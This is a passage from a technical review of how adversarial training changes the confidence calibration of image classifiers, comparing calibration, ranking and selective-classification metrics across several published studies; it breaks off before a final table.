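# How adversarial training affects the calibration of a classifier's confidence

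## What do calibration and adversarial training mean?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label and a number that should be the probability that the label is right. Calibration is how closely those numbers match how often the labels are right. Adversarial training is a defence against manipulated pictures. An algorithm makes small alterations to the training pictures, designed to cause mistakes, and the classifier learns from the altered pictures. The aim is robustness, meaning that small alterations change its labels less often. Adversarial training also changes the probabilities.

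Researchers have described this side effect in ways that are hard to reconcile. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, calls such models "significantly underconfident". *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) took its robust models from that leaderboard but judged their calibration more favorably. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) warns that models under attack can make mistakes confidently enough that a system designed to reject uncertain answers accepts them. Some of this disagreement is real, but much of it comes from differences in vocabulary, which exact definitions resolve.

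### Confidence and calibration error

A network that chooses among K classes ends in K raw scores, the logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that largest probability is the confidence. Nothing in the formula guarantees that a confidence of 0.8 goes with an 80% chance of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

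P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

No finite test set allows a check at every value of p. The usual workaround is to sort the predictions into M bins of equal width by confidence, and to compare accuracy with mean confidence inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin Bₘ by its share of the n predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

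Suppose a classifier labels 100 images. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 of those right, an accuracy of 0.8. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 28 right, an accuracy of 0.7. Both gaps are 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10. Yet mean confidence over all 100 images is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.76, a difference of only 0.02, because the classifier is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, and the two errors almost cancel in the average. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) notes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that one model can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

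ECE ignores the sign of the gaps, so an ECE of 0.10 doesn't show whether a model's confidence is too high or too low. ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, which puts the two groups in the example in separate bins. With only two bins, split at 0.5, all 100 images would fall in the same bin and the ECE would drop to 0.02.

### Direction, confidence on errors, and ranking

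A classifier is usually called overconfident on a set of inputs when its mean confidence there exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident when its mean confidence is lower than its accuracy. Grabinski and colleagues instead use "over-confidence" for the mean confidence on wrong answers only, which is more plainly called confidence on errors. In the example, 12 of the 24 errors have a confidence of 0.9 and the other 12 have 0.6, so confidence on errors is 0.75.

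A high value is not in itself a calibration fault. A perfectly calibrated classifier that always reports 0.9 is wrong one time in ten, and each of those mistakes has a confidence of 0.9. A low value is no proof of good calibration either, since a model can get there by lowering its confidence on everything, right answers included. An identity ties the two notions together:

mean confidence − accuracy = (confidence on errors × error rate) − (shortfall on right answers × accuracy)

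The shortfall is one minus the mean confidence on right answers. For the 100 images, the difference between the two products is 0.18 − 0.16 = 0.02. If training lowers confidence on both right and wrong answers, the first product shrinks and the second grows. The model is then less "over-confident" in the sense used by Grabinski and colleagues, and it may also be underconfident in the usual sense.

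Confidence can also be judged by its ranking, meaning whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. One measure is the AUROC for errors, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the example it is 0.57, while random scores would give 0.5. Good calibration does not ensure good ranking. As Valdenegro-Toro points out, a classifier that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence on every input has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

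Ranking matters most when a system may decline to answer. In selective classification, the system accepts a prediction if its confidence reaches a threshold τ and otherwise rejects it, perhaps passing the case to a person. Coverage is the share of predictions it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. In the example, a τ of 0.8 gives a coverage of 0.6 and a selective risk of 0.2. Lowering τ to 0.5 raises coverage to 1 and selective risk to 0.24.

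A single threshold describes a single way of using the system, so comparisons between methods need a summary over all thresholds. The older summary, AURC, is the subject of *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) and averages selective risk over coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that a few errors at the very top of the confidence order can dominate that average. They replace selective risk with generalised risk, the share of *all* inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong. The area under that curve is the AUGRC:

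AUGRC = ∫₀¹ P(wrong and accepted) d(coverage)

It is the rate of undetected mistakes averaged over all coverages. It runs from 0 to ½, and lower is better. Tables often print it multiplied by 100 or 1,000. For ordinary right-or-wrong scoring there is a closed form:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

The last term is the best value any ranking could achieve at that accuracy. The 100 images give 0.108, compared with 0.120 for random confidence and 0.029 for a perfect ranking, so this classifier's confidence would be a poor guide to when it should abstain.

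The Brier score takes in calibration and ranking at once. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest:

Brier = (1/K) Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)², averaged over inputs

It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. This protects it against the constant-confidence trick. But Traub and colleagues consider it unsuitable for judging selective classifiers because it mixes calibration with ranking. The table uses the example to show why, comparing the original confidences with two alternatives that leave all 100 answers unchanged, assuming two classes and breaking ties at random.

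| Confidence reported | ECE | Confidence on errors | AUGRC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.108 | 0.190 |
| 0.76 on every image | 0 | 0.76 | 0.120 | 0.182 |
| 0.8 and 0.7 (each group's accuracy) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.108 | 0.180 |

The uninformative constant has a better Brier score than the original but a worse AUGRC. Calibration goes from poor to perfect, but confidence on errors barely changes.

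### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for poor calibration, which Guo and colleagues made popular, divides every logit by one positive number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The engineer trains the network as usual, freezes it, and picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy (the negative log of the probability on the correct class) on held-out validation images. The largest logit stays the largest, so predictions and accuracy don't change. But T is the method's only parameter, and it moves both confidences in the example in the same direction, when the 0.9 should come down and the 0.6 should go up.

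### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example for a correctly classified image x is another valid image x′ that lies within a distance ε of x but gets a different label from the classifier. The number ε is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes that is the field's main benchmark. This lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Croce and colleagues use 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Changes this small should not alter the true label, so a different prediction counts as the classifier's mistake.

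Checking every permitted alteration is out of reach for large networks, so attackers search. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. In its ℓ∞ form it goes as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
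2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss on the correct label.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project back: set any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value, and keep the image within the valid colour range.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

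In one line, with Π for the projection, L for the loss and θ for the network's weights:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every permitted alteration. An attack gives only an upper bound on it, because failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to the classifier's high confidence. When the probability on the correct class is almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is almost exactly 0, which leaves PGD unable to find a useful direction. A classifier can therefore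 look robust merely because its logits are large. Dividing the logits by a constant, as in temperature scaling, restores the gradient without changing the predicted classes.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, and the other tries to increase a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which does not change when the logits are rescaled. The other two are FAB, which searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's prediction, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model. Each attack runs on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify, and an image counts as robust if all four attacks fail.

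### Training on attacked inputs

Ordinary training picks the weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training, in the form Mądry and colleagues gave it, minimises the average *worst-case* loss within the budget:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of images, the attacker uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum. The trainer then takes an ordinary gradient step on the attacked images to work toward the outer minimum. These two steps repeat until training ends, with new perturbations each time because the network has changed. The label y stays that of the original image, so the network has to put high probability on "cat" for the least cat-like version of a cat image that PGD could find.

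In this objective the unaltered image has no term of its own. TRADES, the best-known variant, gives it one. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts: ordinary errors on clean images, and right answers that lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted alteration can tip them over. Their loss has a term for each. In the form that appears in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), with p(x) for the vector of softmax probabilities, it reads:

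minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over x′ of KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x) ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the clean and attacked predictions, without using the label. PGD now searches for the alteration that moves the predicted probabilities furthest, whether or not the answer becomes wrong. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of x because the difference and its gradient are both zero at x. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ and set to 1 or 6 in their main experiments, controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Since the penalty acts on whole probability vectors, TRADES constrains confidence directly, whereas the plain objective constrains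 it only through the loss on the label.

### Calibrated on which inputs?

The probability in the definition of calibration is taken over a distribution of images and labels. If that distribution changes, confidence and accuracy can change by different amounts, so a classifier is well calibrated only with respect to a particular set of inputs. Three kinds of input are common in this literature: clean images; corrupted images, which have noise or blur that no attacker chose; and attacked images, which someone altered to target the classifier being tested.

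A classifier can be underconfident on clean images and overconfident under attack. For example, a hypothetical classifier has a mean confidence of 0.70 on clean images and an accuracy of 85%, so it is underconfident by 0.15. Under attack, its mean confidence is 0.60 and its accuracy is 50%, so it is overconfident by 0.10. Temperature scaling cannot correct both errors, because a T below 1 that raises clean confidence to 0.85 also raises confidence under attack, which is already too high. Guo and colleagues state that temperature scaling assumes validation and test images come from the same distribution.

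The distribution of attacked images depends on both the model and the attack, so two classifiers evaluated under "PGD at 8/255" are tested on different images. Attacks also affect confidence differently. PGD on the cross-entropy loss can keep lowering the correct class's probability after the image is misclassified, which raises the total probability of the wrong classes. AutoAttack stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds, so it is better suited to counting errors than to finding the most confident ones. A calibration figure under attack therefore needs to be reported with the attack, norm and budget.

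ECE is also hard to interpret for models that are right less than half the time, as Grabinski and colleagues caution. A ten-class model that is wrong on every image with a confidence of 0.15 has an ECE of only 0.15. AUGRC, by contrast, can look poor even when a model ranks its answers well, because it cannot fall below 0.125 at 50% accuracy.

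## How well calibrated are adversarially trained classifiers on inputs nobody has attacked?

On clean images, most adversarially trained classifiers are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their confidence implies. The best evidence comes from Croce and colleagues, who measured the calibration of a large set of models from their leaderboard. Grabinski and colleagues studied many of the same models and published conflicting averages, in which robust models are far better calibrated than standard ones. The two papers nearly agree about the robust models but disagree about the standard ones, and the higher of the two figures for standard models cannot be an ordinary expected calibration error (ECE).

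### The RobustBench measurements

The CIFAR-10 models that Croce and colleagues analysed come from papers and preprints published up to June 2021. All are residual networks, either ResNets or the wider WideResNets, so the results describe an older generation of robust models. The main group defends against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. The comparison model is a WideResNet with ordinary training, which classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and none under attack.

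With 15 confidence bins, the standard model has an ECE of 0.04. The ℓ∞-robust models average 0.21, and the worst reaches 0.70. The best temperature is below 1 for most of the robust models, a sign of underconfidence.

An ECE of 0.21 is a large error. A robust model with a clean accuracy of 87%, which is typical for this group, would have a mean confidence of only 0.66 if it were underconfident in every bin. A temperature of about 0.7 would raise a confidence of 0.66 to 0.87, assuming the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other nine classes. A likely reason for the underconfidence is that these networks were trained on attacked images, which are harder to classify than clean ones.

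The model with an ECE of 0.70, by Pang and colleagues, is an outlier. Its clean accuracy is 85%, so its mean confidence must be about 0.15, close to the minimum of 0.10 for a ten-class model. Grabinski and colleagues explain that the model normalises the network's features and the weights of its last layer, which can limit how far apart the logits get. If the logits were plain cosines between −1 and 1, for example, confidence with ten classes could not exceed about 0.45. The same architecture also had unusually low confidence when Grabinski and colleagues gave it ordinary training, so adversarial training isn't the only cause. Leaving this model out lowers the average ECE only from 0.21 to about 0.20, if that average covers all 39 ℓ∞ models that the leaderboard offered for download.

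Temperature scaling greatly narrows the difference in calibration between robust and standard models but does not close it. Guo and colleagues chose the temperature that minimised cross-entropy. Croce and colleagues instead tried temperatures in steps of 0.001 and kept the one with the lowest ECE, so a badly chosen temperature cannot explain the remaining difference. They mention no separate validation images for this search, so the ECEs after rescaling may be slightly too low. They conclude that developers should also work on calibration during adversarial training.

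The standard model and one by Ding and colleagues are the only overconfident models in the ℓ∞ comparison. The second was trained adversarially to maximise the margin, the distance from each image to the nearest decision boundary. Its training adapts the size of the perturbation to each image, while most methods use one fixed budget. This suggests that whether a robust model is underconfident depends on how its training sets the perturbations.

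The results for models trained against ℓ2 attacks support the same interpretation. The ℓ2 norm measures the overall (Euclidean) size of an alteration, and the leaderboard's limit is 0.5 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Most of these models are again underconfident and have a higher ECE than the standard model, before and after rescaling. Only the standard model and two models that maximise the margin are overconfident.

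Two models are exceptions to the poorer calibration. A ResNet-50 by Engstrom and colleagues has an ECE of 0.014 without rescaling, against 0.037 for the standard model, and keeps 69% accuracy under attack. After rescaling, a model by Gowal and colleagues reaches 0.010 against 0.011, a difference too small to matter. Croce and colleagues write that ℓ2 models "can be on the contrary *more calibrated* by default", but their appendix shows this for only one model. That model still shows that a network can be both robust to ℓ2 attacks and well calibrated on clean images.

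### A study that seems to show the opposite

Grabinski and colleagues compared each of 71 robust models from the leaderboard with a standard model of the same architecture. Of these pairs, 49 are for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and five for ImageNet. The researchers trained the standard CIFAR models themselves, without adversarial examples or extra data, and took the standard ImageNet models from a public library. Pairing helps to separate the effect of training from that of architecture, and the case of the normalised network shows why this is useful.

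The pairs are not perfectly matched, though. Some robust models had extra training data that their partners lacked, and some standard models are weak. Nineteen of the 49 standard CIFAR-10 models have clean accuracy below 90%. In ten pairs the robust model is more accurate on clean images, although adversarial training normally reduces clean accuracy.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, Grabinski and colleagues report a mean ECE of 0.19 for the robust models and 0.67 for the standard ones. Side by side, the two studies look like this:

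| ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images | Croce and colleagues | Grabinski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained (ℓ∞) models, mean | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Standard models | 0.04 (one model) | 0.67 (mean) |

The figures for robust models are close, as expected from overlapping collections. The conflict is in the second row, which covers standard models. If standard models really had an ECE of 0.67, adversarial training would greatly improve calibration, but if the true value is around 0.04, adversarial training makes calibration about five times worse.

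### Testing the figure of 0.67

A simple upper limit on ECE settles which figure to believe. Within a bin, the gap between accuracy and confidence is the absolute value of an average. Each image contributes 1 minus its confidence if the answer is right, and 0 minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, so over all bins

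ECE ≤ P(right) × (mean shortfall on right answers) + P(wrong) × (mean confidence on errors)

These are the two products from the identity for mean confidence minus accuracy, added instead of subtracted.

Thirty of the 49 standard CIFAR-10 models are about 95% accurate. Suppose a standard model is right on 95% of images, with a mean confidence of 0.97 on its right answers and 0.80 on its errors. Its ECE cannot exceed 0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.80, or about 0.07.

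The weaker models don't explain the ECE of 0.67. The 49 models average about 92% accuracy. A model with that accuracy is wrong on 8% of images, so even if it gave every wrong answer a confidence of 1, its errors could add at most 0.08 to the limit on its ECE. The other 0.59 would have to come from right answers, whose mean confidence could then be at most about 0.36. An ECE of 0.67 would therefore make standard models extremely underconfident, but Grabinski and colleagues write that the standard models in their plots "exhibit high confidence in all their predictions, both correct and incorrect".

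The paper does not explain the 0.67, so any explanation has to be inferred from its published numbers. One possible explanation is how the paper defines ECE, but its results for robust models count against this. Grabinski and colleagues apply an adjustable exponent p to the gaps before averaging them, and they do not state its value. The usual ECE has p = 1, and larger values give more weight to the largest gaps. In the 95% example, setting p to 2 would raise the limit only from 0.07 to 0.26, and it would take a p of about 7 to allow 0.67. But ECE never falls as p rises, so an exponent that large should also have pushed the ECE of the robust models well above the 0.21 that Croce and colleagues found. Grabinski and colleagues report 0.19 for those models.

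A mix-up between ECE and confidence on errors better explains the standard models' figures. Their reported mean ECE is 0.67 on clean images, 0.68 under PGD and 0.66 under Square Attack, although their accuracy drops from about 92% to below 20% under PGD. An ordinary ECE should change a great deal with such a drop, but confidence on errors need not. Grabinski and colleagues also introduce their chart of CIFAR-10 ECE values as evidence of reduced "over-confidence", their term for confidence on errors. This explanation also fits the robust models poorly, since their reported value of 0.19 looks like an ordinary ECE.

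Whatever its source, the 0.67 can't serve as a baseline for judging adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 results of Grabinski and colleagues can't be used instead, because they show no meaningful difference between standard and robust models. The mean clean ECE is 0.31 for standard models and 0.30 for robust ones, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.17. On ImageNet they found a lower ECE for the robust models, but they decline to generalise from only five of them, and the doubts about the CIFAR-10 calculation also apply to the ImageNet one.

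### Confidence on errors, and ranking

Grabinski and colleagues found that, on clean images from all three datasets, robust models are generally less confident in their wrong answers than standard models are. This finding does not depend on the ECE calculation. It is compatible with the underconfidence that Croce and colleagues measured, because lower confidence on every answer produces both.

In an earlier workshop version of their paper, Grabinski and colleagues concluded that adversarial training "provides better calibrated models". In the full paper, they write that robust models "are not always better calibrated than vanilla models especially on clean data", but are consistently less over-confident by the paper's definition.

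Lower confidence on errors would be more useful if it made errors easier to spot, but on clean images it does not. The average curves for telling right answers from wrong ones by confidence are very similar for robust and standard CIFAR-10 models, with standard models slightly ahead on precision and recall. On ImageNet the standard model is also the best of those compared on clean images. For two architectures, Grabinski and colleagues give the AUROC for errors on clean CIFAR-10 images:

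| Architecture | Training | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | standard | 0.896 |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 0.852 |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial, with modified pooling | 0.890 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | standard | 0.933 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | adversarial | 0.885 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | adversarial, with learnable activation functions | 0.897 |

Standard training ranks best within each architecture. Adversarial training does worse by about 0.04 to 0.05 on the unmodified networks, and the two modifications recover part of that difference. Modified pooling filters out high frequencies that would otherwise distort the network's internal feature maps when it shrinks them. Learnable activation functions replace the fixed function (usually ReLU, which sets negative values to zero) that the network applies between layers.

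Grabinski and colleagues found that both modifications keep confidence high on correct predictions and lower it on wrong ones. They repeated the pooling result with ten random seeds, but had only one model for the activation functions, which they call a sparse basis. The robust models in the table also come from different research groups with different training recipes, so the modifications may not explain the whole effect.

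### Corrupted images

Noise, blur, fog and compression lower a classifier's accuracy even when nobody is attacking it. A standard model usually stays too confident on these inputs, so a training method that lowers confidence or preserves accuracy could improve calibration. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) found that adversarial training can do both, depending on the perturbation budget.

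They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth class of ImageNet. They tested on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-100-C, versions of the test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. For each training method, they tried a range of budgets and kept the one with the highest accuracy on corrupted images. The selected budgets were small. On CIFAR-10 they were 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm, an eighth and a fifth of the leaderboard's budgets for those norms.

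| Training | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE | ImageNet-100-C accuracy | ImageNet-100-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 0.166 | 47.5% | 0.100 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.7% | 0.108 | 47.7% | 0.124 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 83.4% | 0.105 | 48.4% | 0.094 |
| AugMix | 86.6% | 0.069 | 52.3% | 0.075 |
| AugMix and RLAT | 88.5% | 0.045 | 54.8% | 0.047 |

On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training cuts the ECE by more than a third, while clean accuracy falls by less than two percentage points (from 95.1% to 93.6% for ℓ2 training). The adversarially trained networks are still better calibrated after temperature scaling. With temperatures chosen on clean images only, the ECE on corrupted images is 0.113 for the standard network, 0.067 for the ℓ∞-trained one and 0.058 for the ℓ2-trained one. On ImageNet-100-C, ℓ2 training lowers the ECE only slightly, and ℓ∞ training raises it.

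The improvement on CIFAR-10-C at these small budgets may have little to do with lower confidence. Kireev and colleagues do not report whether the standard and ℓ2-trained networks are both overconfident in every bin, but they probably are. If so, each network's mean confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives 0.91 for the standard network and 0.94 for the ℓ2-trained one. The ℓ2-trained network would then be slightly *more* confident on corrupted images, and its better calibration would come from being right much more often.

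The mechanism must be different at the leaderboard's budget of 8/255. Accuracy on corrupted images is 73.8% there, slightly below that of standard training, yet Kireev and colleagues found that ECE on CIFAR-10-C tends to keep falling as the ℓ∞ budget grows. The lower ECE therefore has to come from changes in confidence. They regard this trend as expected, because a classifier that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated. Confidence that is too low for clean images can happen to match the accuracy on corrupted ones.

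AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image, has higher accuracy and lower ECE than adversarial training on both datasets. Combining AugMix with RLAT, a variant of adversarial training by Kireev and colleagues that also perturbs the network's internal features, lowers its ECE from 0.069 to 0.045 on CIFAR-10-C and from 0.075 to 0.047 on ImageNet-100-C. The full version of AugMix also penalises inconsistent predictions across the altered copies, which leaves less room for RLAT to improve calibration. On ImageNet-100-C, its ECE is 0.019 alone and 0.018 with RLAT.

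Grabinski and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 pairs on corrupted images, at the second-highest severity. The robust models generally had much lower confidence on errors. On average, their confidence also ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the standard models' confidence did, although it had not done so on clean images. The robust models did worse on corruptions that change an image's colours or contrast, such as fog, brightness and saturation. In Kireev and colleagues' comparison, fog and contrast were also the corruptions on which every method was less accurate than standard training.

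### Unfamiliar images

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 can only answer with one of ten classes, even when the picture shows something else. No answer is then right, so confidence should be lower than on CIFAR-10 images. Croce and colleagues tested this with images from CIFAR-100, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and pictures of textures. They measured how well confidence separates these from CIFAR-10 images using AUROC, which here is the chance that a random CIFAR-10 image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one.

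Many ℓ∞-robust models were worse than the standard model at detecting unfamiliar images, in line with an earlier study by Song and colleagues. More training data did not help them as much as it helped standard training. Detection depends on the difference in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images, so models that tend towards low confidence can still do badly. A model that gives 0.99 to every familiar image and 0.90 to every unfamiliar one separates the two perfectly, even though it is badly overconfident on the unfamiliar ones. A more cautious model whose confidence ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 on both kinds may not separate them at all.

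The ℓ2-robust models were roughly as good as the standard model at this task, and one by Augustin and colleagues was better. Its training penalises high confidence on unfamiliar images, including images altered by an attacker to raise that confidence. The leaderboard lists three versions of this model, with clean accuracies of 91% to 94% and robust accuracies of 73% to 79% at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so a robust model need not be poor at detecting unfamiliar images.

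## How confident are they in their mistakes when they are attacked?

Under attack, adversarially trained classifiers are much less confident in their mistakes than standard classifiers, and their confidence is far better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. Even so, three strong adversarially trained models would have to withhold their least confident answers, on between 74% and 82% of attacked images, to keep the error rate among their remaining answers at 5%.

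### Standard and robust models under PGD

Grabinski and colleagues attacked both models in each pair with PGD, which uses the network's gradients, and with Square Attack, which does not.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images attacked with PGD, the standard models were on average more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. The robust models stayed more confident when they were right.

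The reversal happens because PGD can keep raising the probability of a wrong class after the label has changed. The few images that a standard model still gets right have moved closer to a decision boundary, which lowers their confidence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports a related effect in 14 classifiers. PGD raised their confidence so much that confidence separated clean from attacked images worse than chance. A robust network's outputs change less within the perturbation budget, so the attack can't raise the probability of a wrong class as much.

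For two architectures, Grabinski and colleagues give the AUROC for errors under both attacks:

| Architecture | Training | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | standard | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial, with modified pooling | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | standard | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | adversarial | 0.964 | 0.982 |
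| WideResNet-28-10 | adversarial, with learnable activation functions | 0.976 | 0.988 |

Under PGD, when one of the standard ResNet-18's right answers is paired with one of its wrong answers, the right answer has the higher confidence in only about 9% of pairs. A system that kept only this model's most confident answers would therefore tend to keep its mistakes. On clean images, the same model was slightly better than its robust counterparts at ranking right answers above wrong ones by confidence.

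Grabinski and colleagues also compared confidence in right answers on clean images with confidence in wrong answers on attacked ones, which is closer to the task of a system that receives both. Under PGD, low confidence identified many of the robust models' errors but none of the standard models' errors.

### Why the advantage shrinks under Square Attack

Under Square Attack, the difference in AUROC between ordinary and adversarial training falls from 0.87 to 0.14 for the ResNet-18 and from 0.69 to 0.07 for the WideResNet. The standard models do almost as well as the robust ones at separating correct answers on clean inputs from wrong answers on attacked inputs. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that robust models overfit the attacks used in training, which are mostly gradient-based.

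The AUROC values in the table don't support that explanation very well. The robust models rank their answers slightly better under Square Attack than under PGD, and their average confidence is almost the same as on clean images. The difference shrinks because the standard models improve so much.

A simpler explanation is that Square Attack stops as soon as the label flips. The altered image has barely crossed a decision boundary, where the two leading classes have similar probabilities and confidence is low. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) makes a similar point about attacks that look for the smallest successful change. The adversarial examples these attacks produce are very close to the boundary, and in a logistic regression model confidence depends on the distance from it. Stopping early makes a standard model seem less confident in its mistakes than it is under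 an attack that continues after the label flips.

The accuracy figures better support overfitting. On the CIFAR datasets, Grabinski and colleagues found that standard models could match or beat robust ones under Square Attack. But the attack may have been weak, since the standard models kept so much of their accuracy. The ImageNet results count against overfitting. A standard ResNet-50 drops from 76% accuracy on clean images to 11% under Square Attack, while the five robust models keep between 42% and 61%.

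### Calibration error when almost every answer is wrong

On CIFAR-100 images attacked with PGD, Grabinski and colleagues report a mean ECE of 0.22 for standard models and 0.23 for robust ones. These scores are nearly equal, even though the standard models are more confident when they are wrong than when they are right, and the robust models are not.

If a model gets every image wrong, its ECE equals its average confidence on those errors. If it gets 2% of the images right, those answers can contribute at most 0.02 to the ECE, however confident the model is in them. The ECE therefore barely changes if the model is less confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even though this reversal makes its confidence misleading.

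The robust CIFAR-100 models still get roughly 19% to 37% of images right under AutoAttack, so their ECE reflects right answers as well as wrong ones. The values 0.22 and 0.23 therefore measure different quantities, and Grabinski and colleagues call ECE "not meaningful" in this case.

The results for the robust CIFAR-10 models are easier to interpret because most of these models are right more than half the time under attack. Their mean ECE rises from 0.19 on clean images to 0.27 under PGD, so their calibration gets worse, but ECE doesn't show whether they are overconfident or underconfident.

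### Does more robust accuracy bring better ranking?

Robust models can compare well with standard ones and still make many confident mistakes. Sournac and colleagues tested this by comparing adversarial training methods under the same conditions. They used each method to train WideResNet-34-10 and the smaller PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with four kinds of data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and three random seeds.

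Six of the methods already existed, and the seventh is their own proposal. The existing ones are:

- AT, the plain adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues
- TRADES
- AT-AWP and TRADES-AWP, which add adversarial weight perturbation: they also alter the network's weights during training, to make robustness carry over better to new images
- IKL-AT, which replaces the Kullback–Leibler penalty in TRADES with a modified version
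- TRADES-EMFF, which adds components that estimate how much evidence the network has for each class.

The existing methods rank their answers by entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread over the classes. Low entropy usually means high confidence.

Sournac and colleagues conclude that higher robust accuracy does not reliably improve selective classification. Their main example is the larger network on CIFAR-10, with results averaged over clean and AutoAttack images and over the four augmentations. IKL-AT is more accurate than AT (69.90% against 68.05%) but has a worse AUGRC (8.00 against 7.85, multiplied by 100). AT-AWP is about as accurate as AT (68.07%) but also has a worse AUGRC (8.02).

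The difference between IKL-AT and AT is small, and which one does better depends on the augmentation. AT has a better AUGRC with AugMix and Cutout, which masks part of each image, while IKL-AT has a better AUGRC with basic augmentation and AutoAugment, which applies learned combinations of image changes. Besides a different loss function, the IKL-AT runs used weight perturbation and a different learning-rate schedule.

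IKL-AT's disadvantage comes entirely from clean images, where its average AUGRC is 4.2, compared with 3.2 for AT. Under AutoAttack, IKL-AT does better than AT, with 11.8 against 12.5. The example therefore does not show that IKL-AT is the worse selective classifier under attack.

### Separating accuracy from ranking

The formula from Traub and colleagues splits AUGRC into a part due to accuracy and a part added by imperfect ranking. The table below shows this split under AutoAttack, calculated from the results of Sournac and colleagues for CIFAR-10 with the larger network and basic augmentation. The last column shows the same models' AUROC under PGD with 20 steps (PGD-20).

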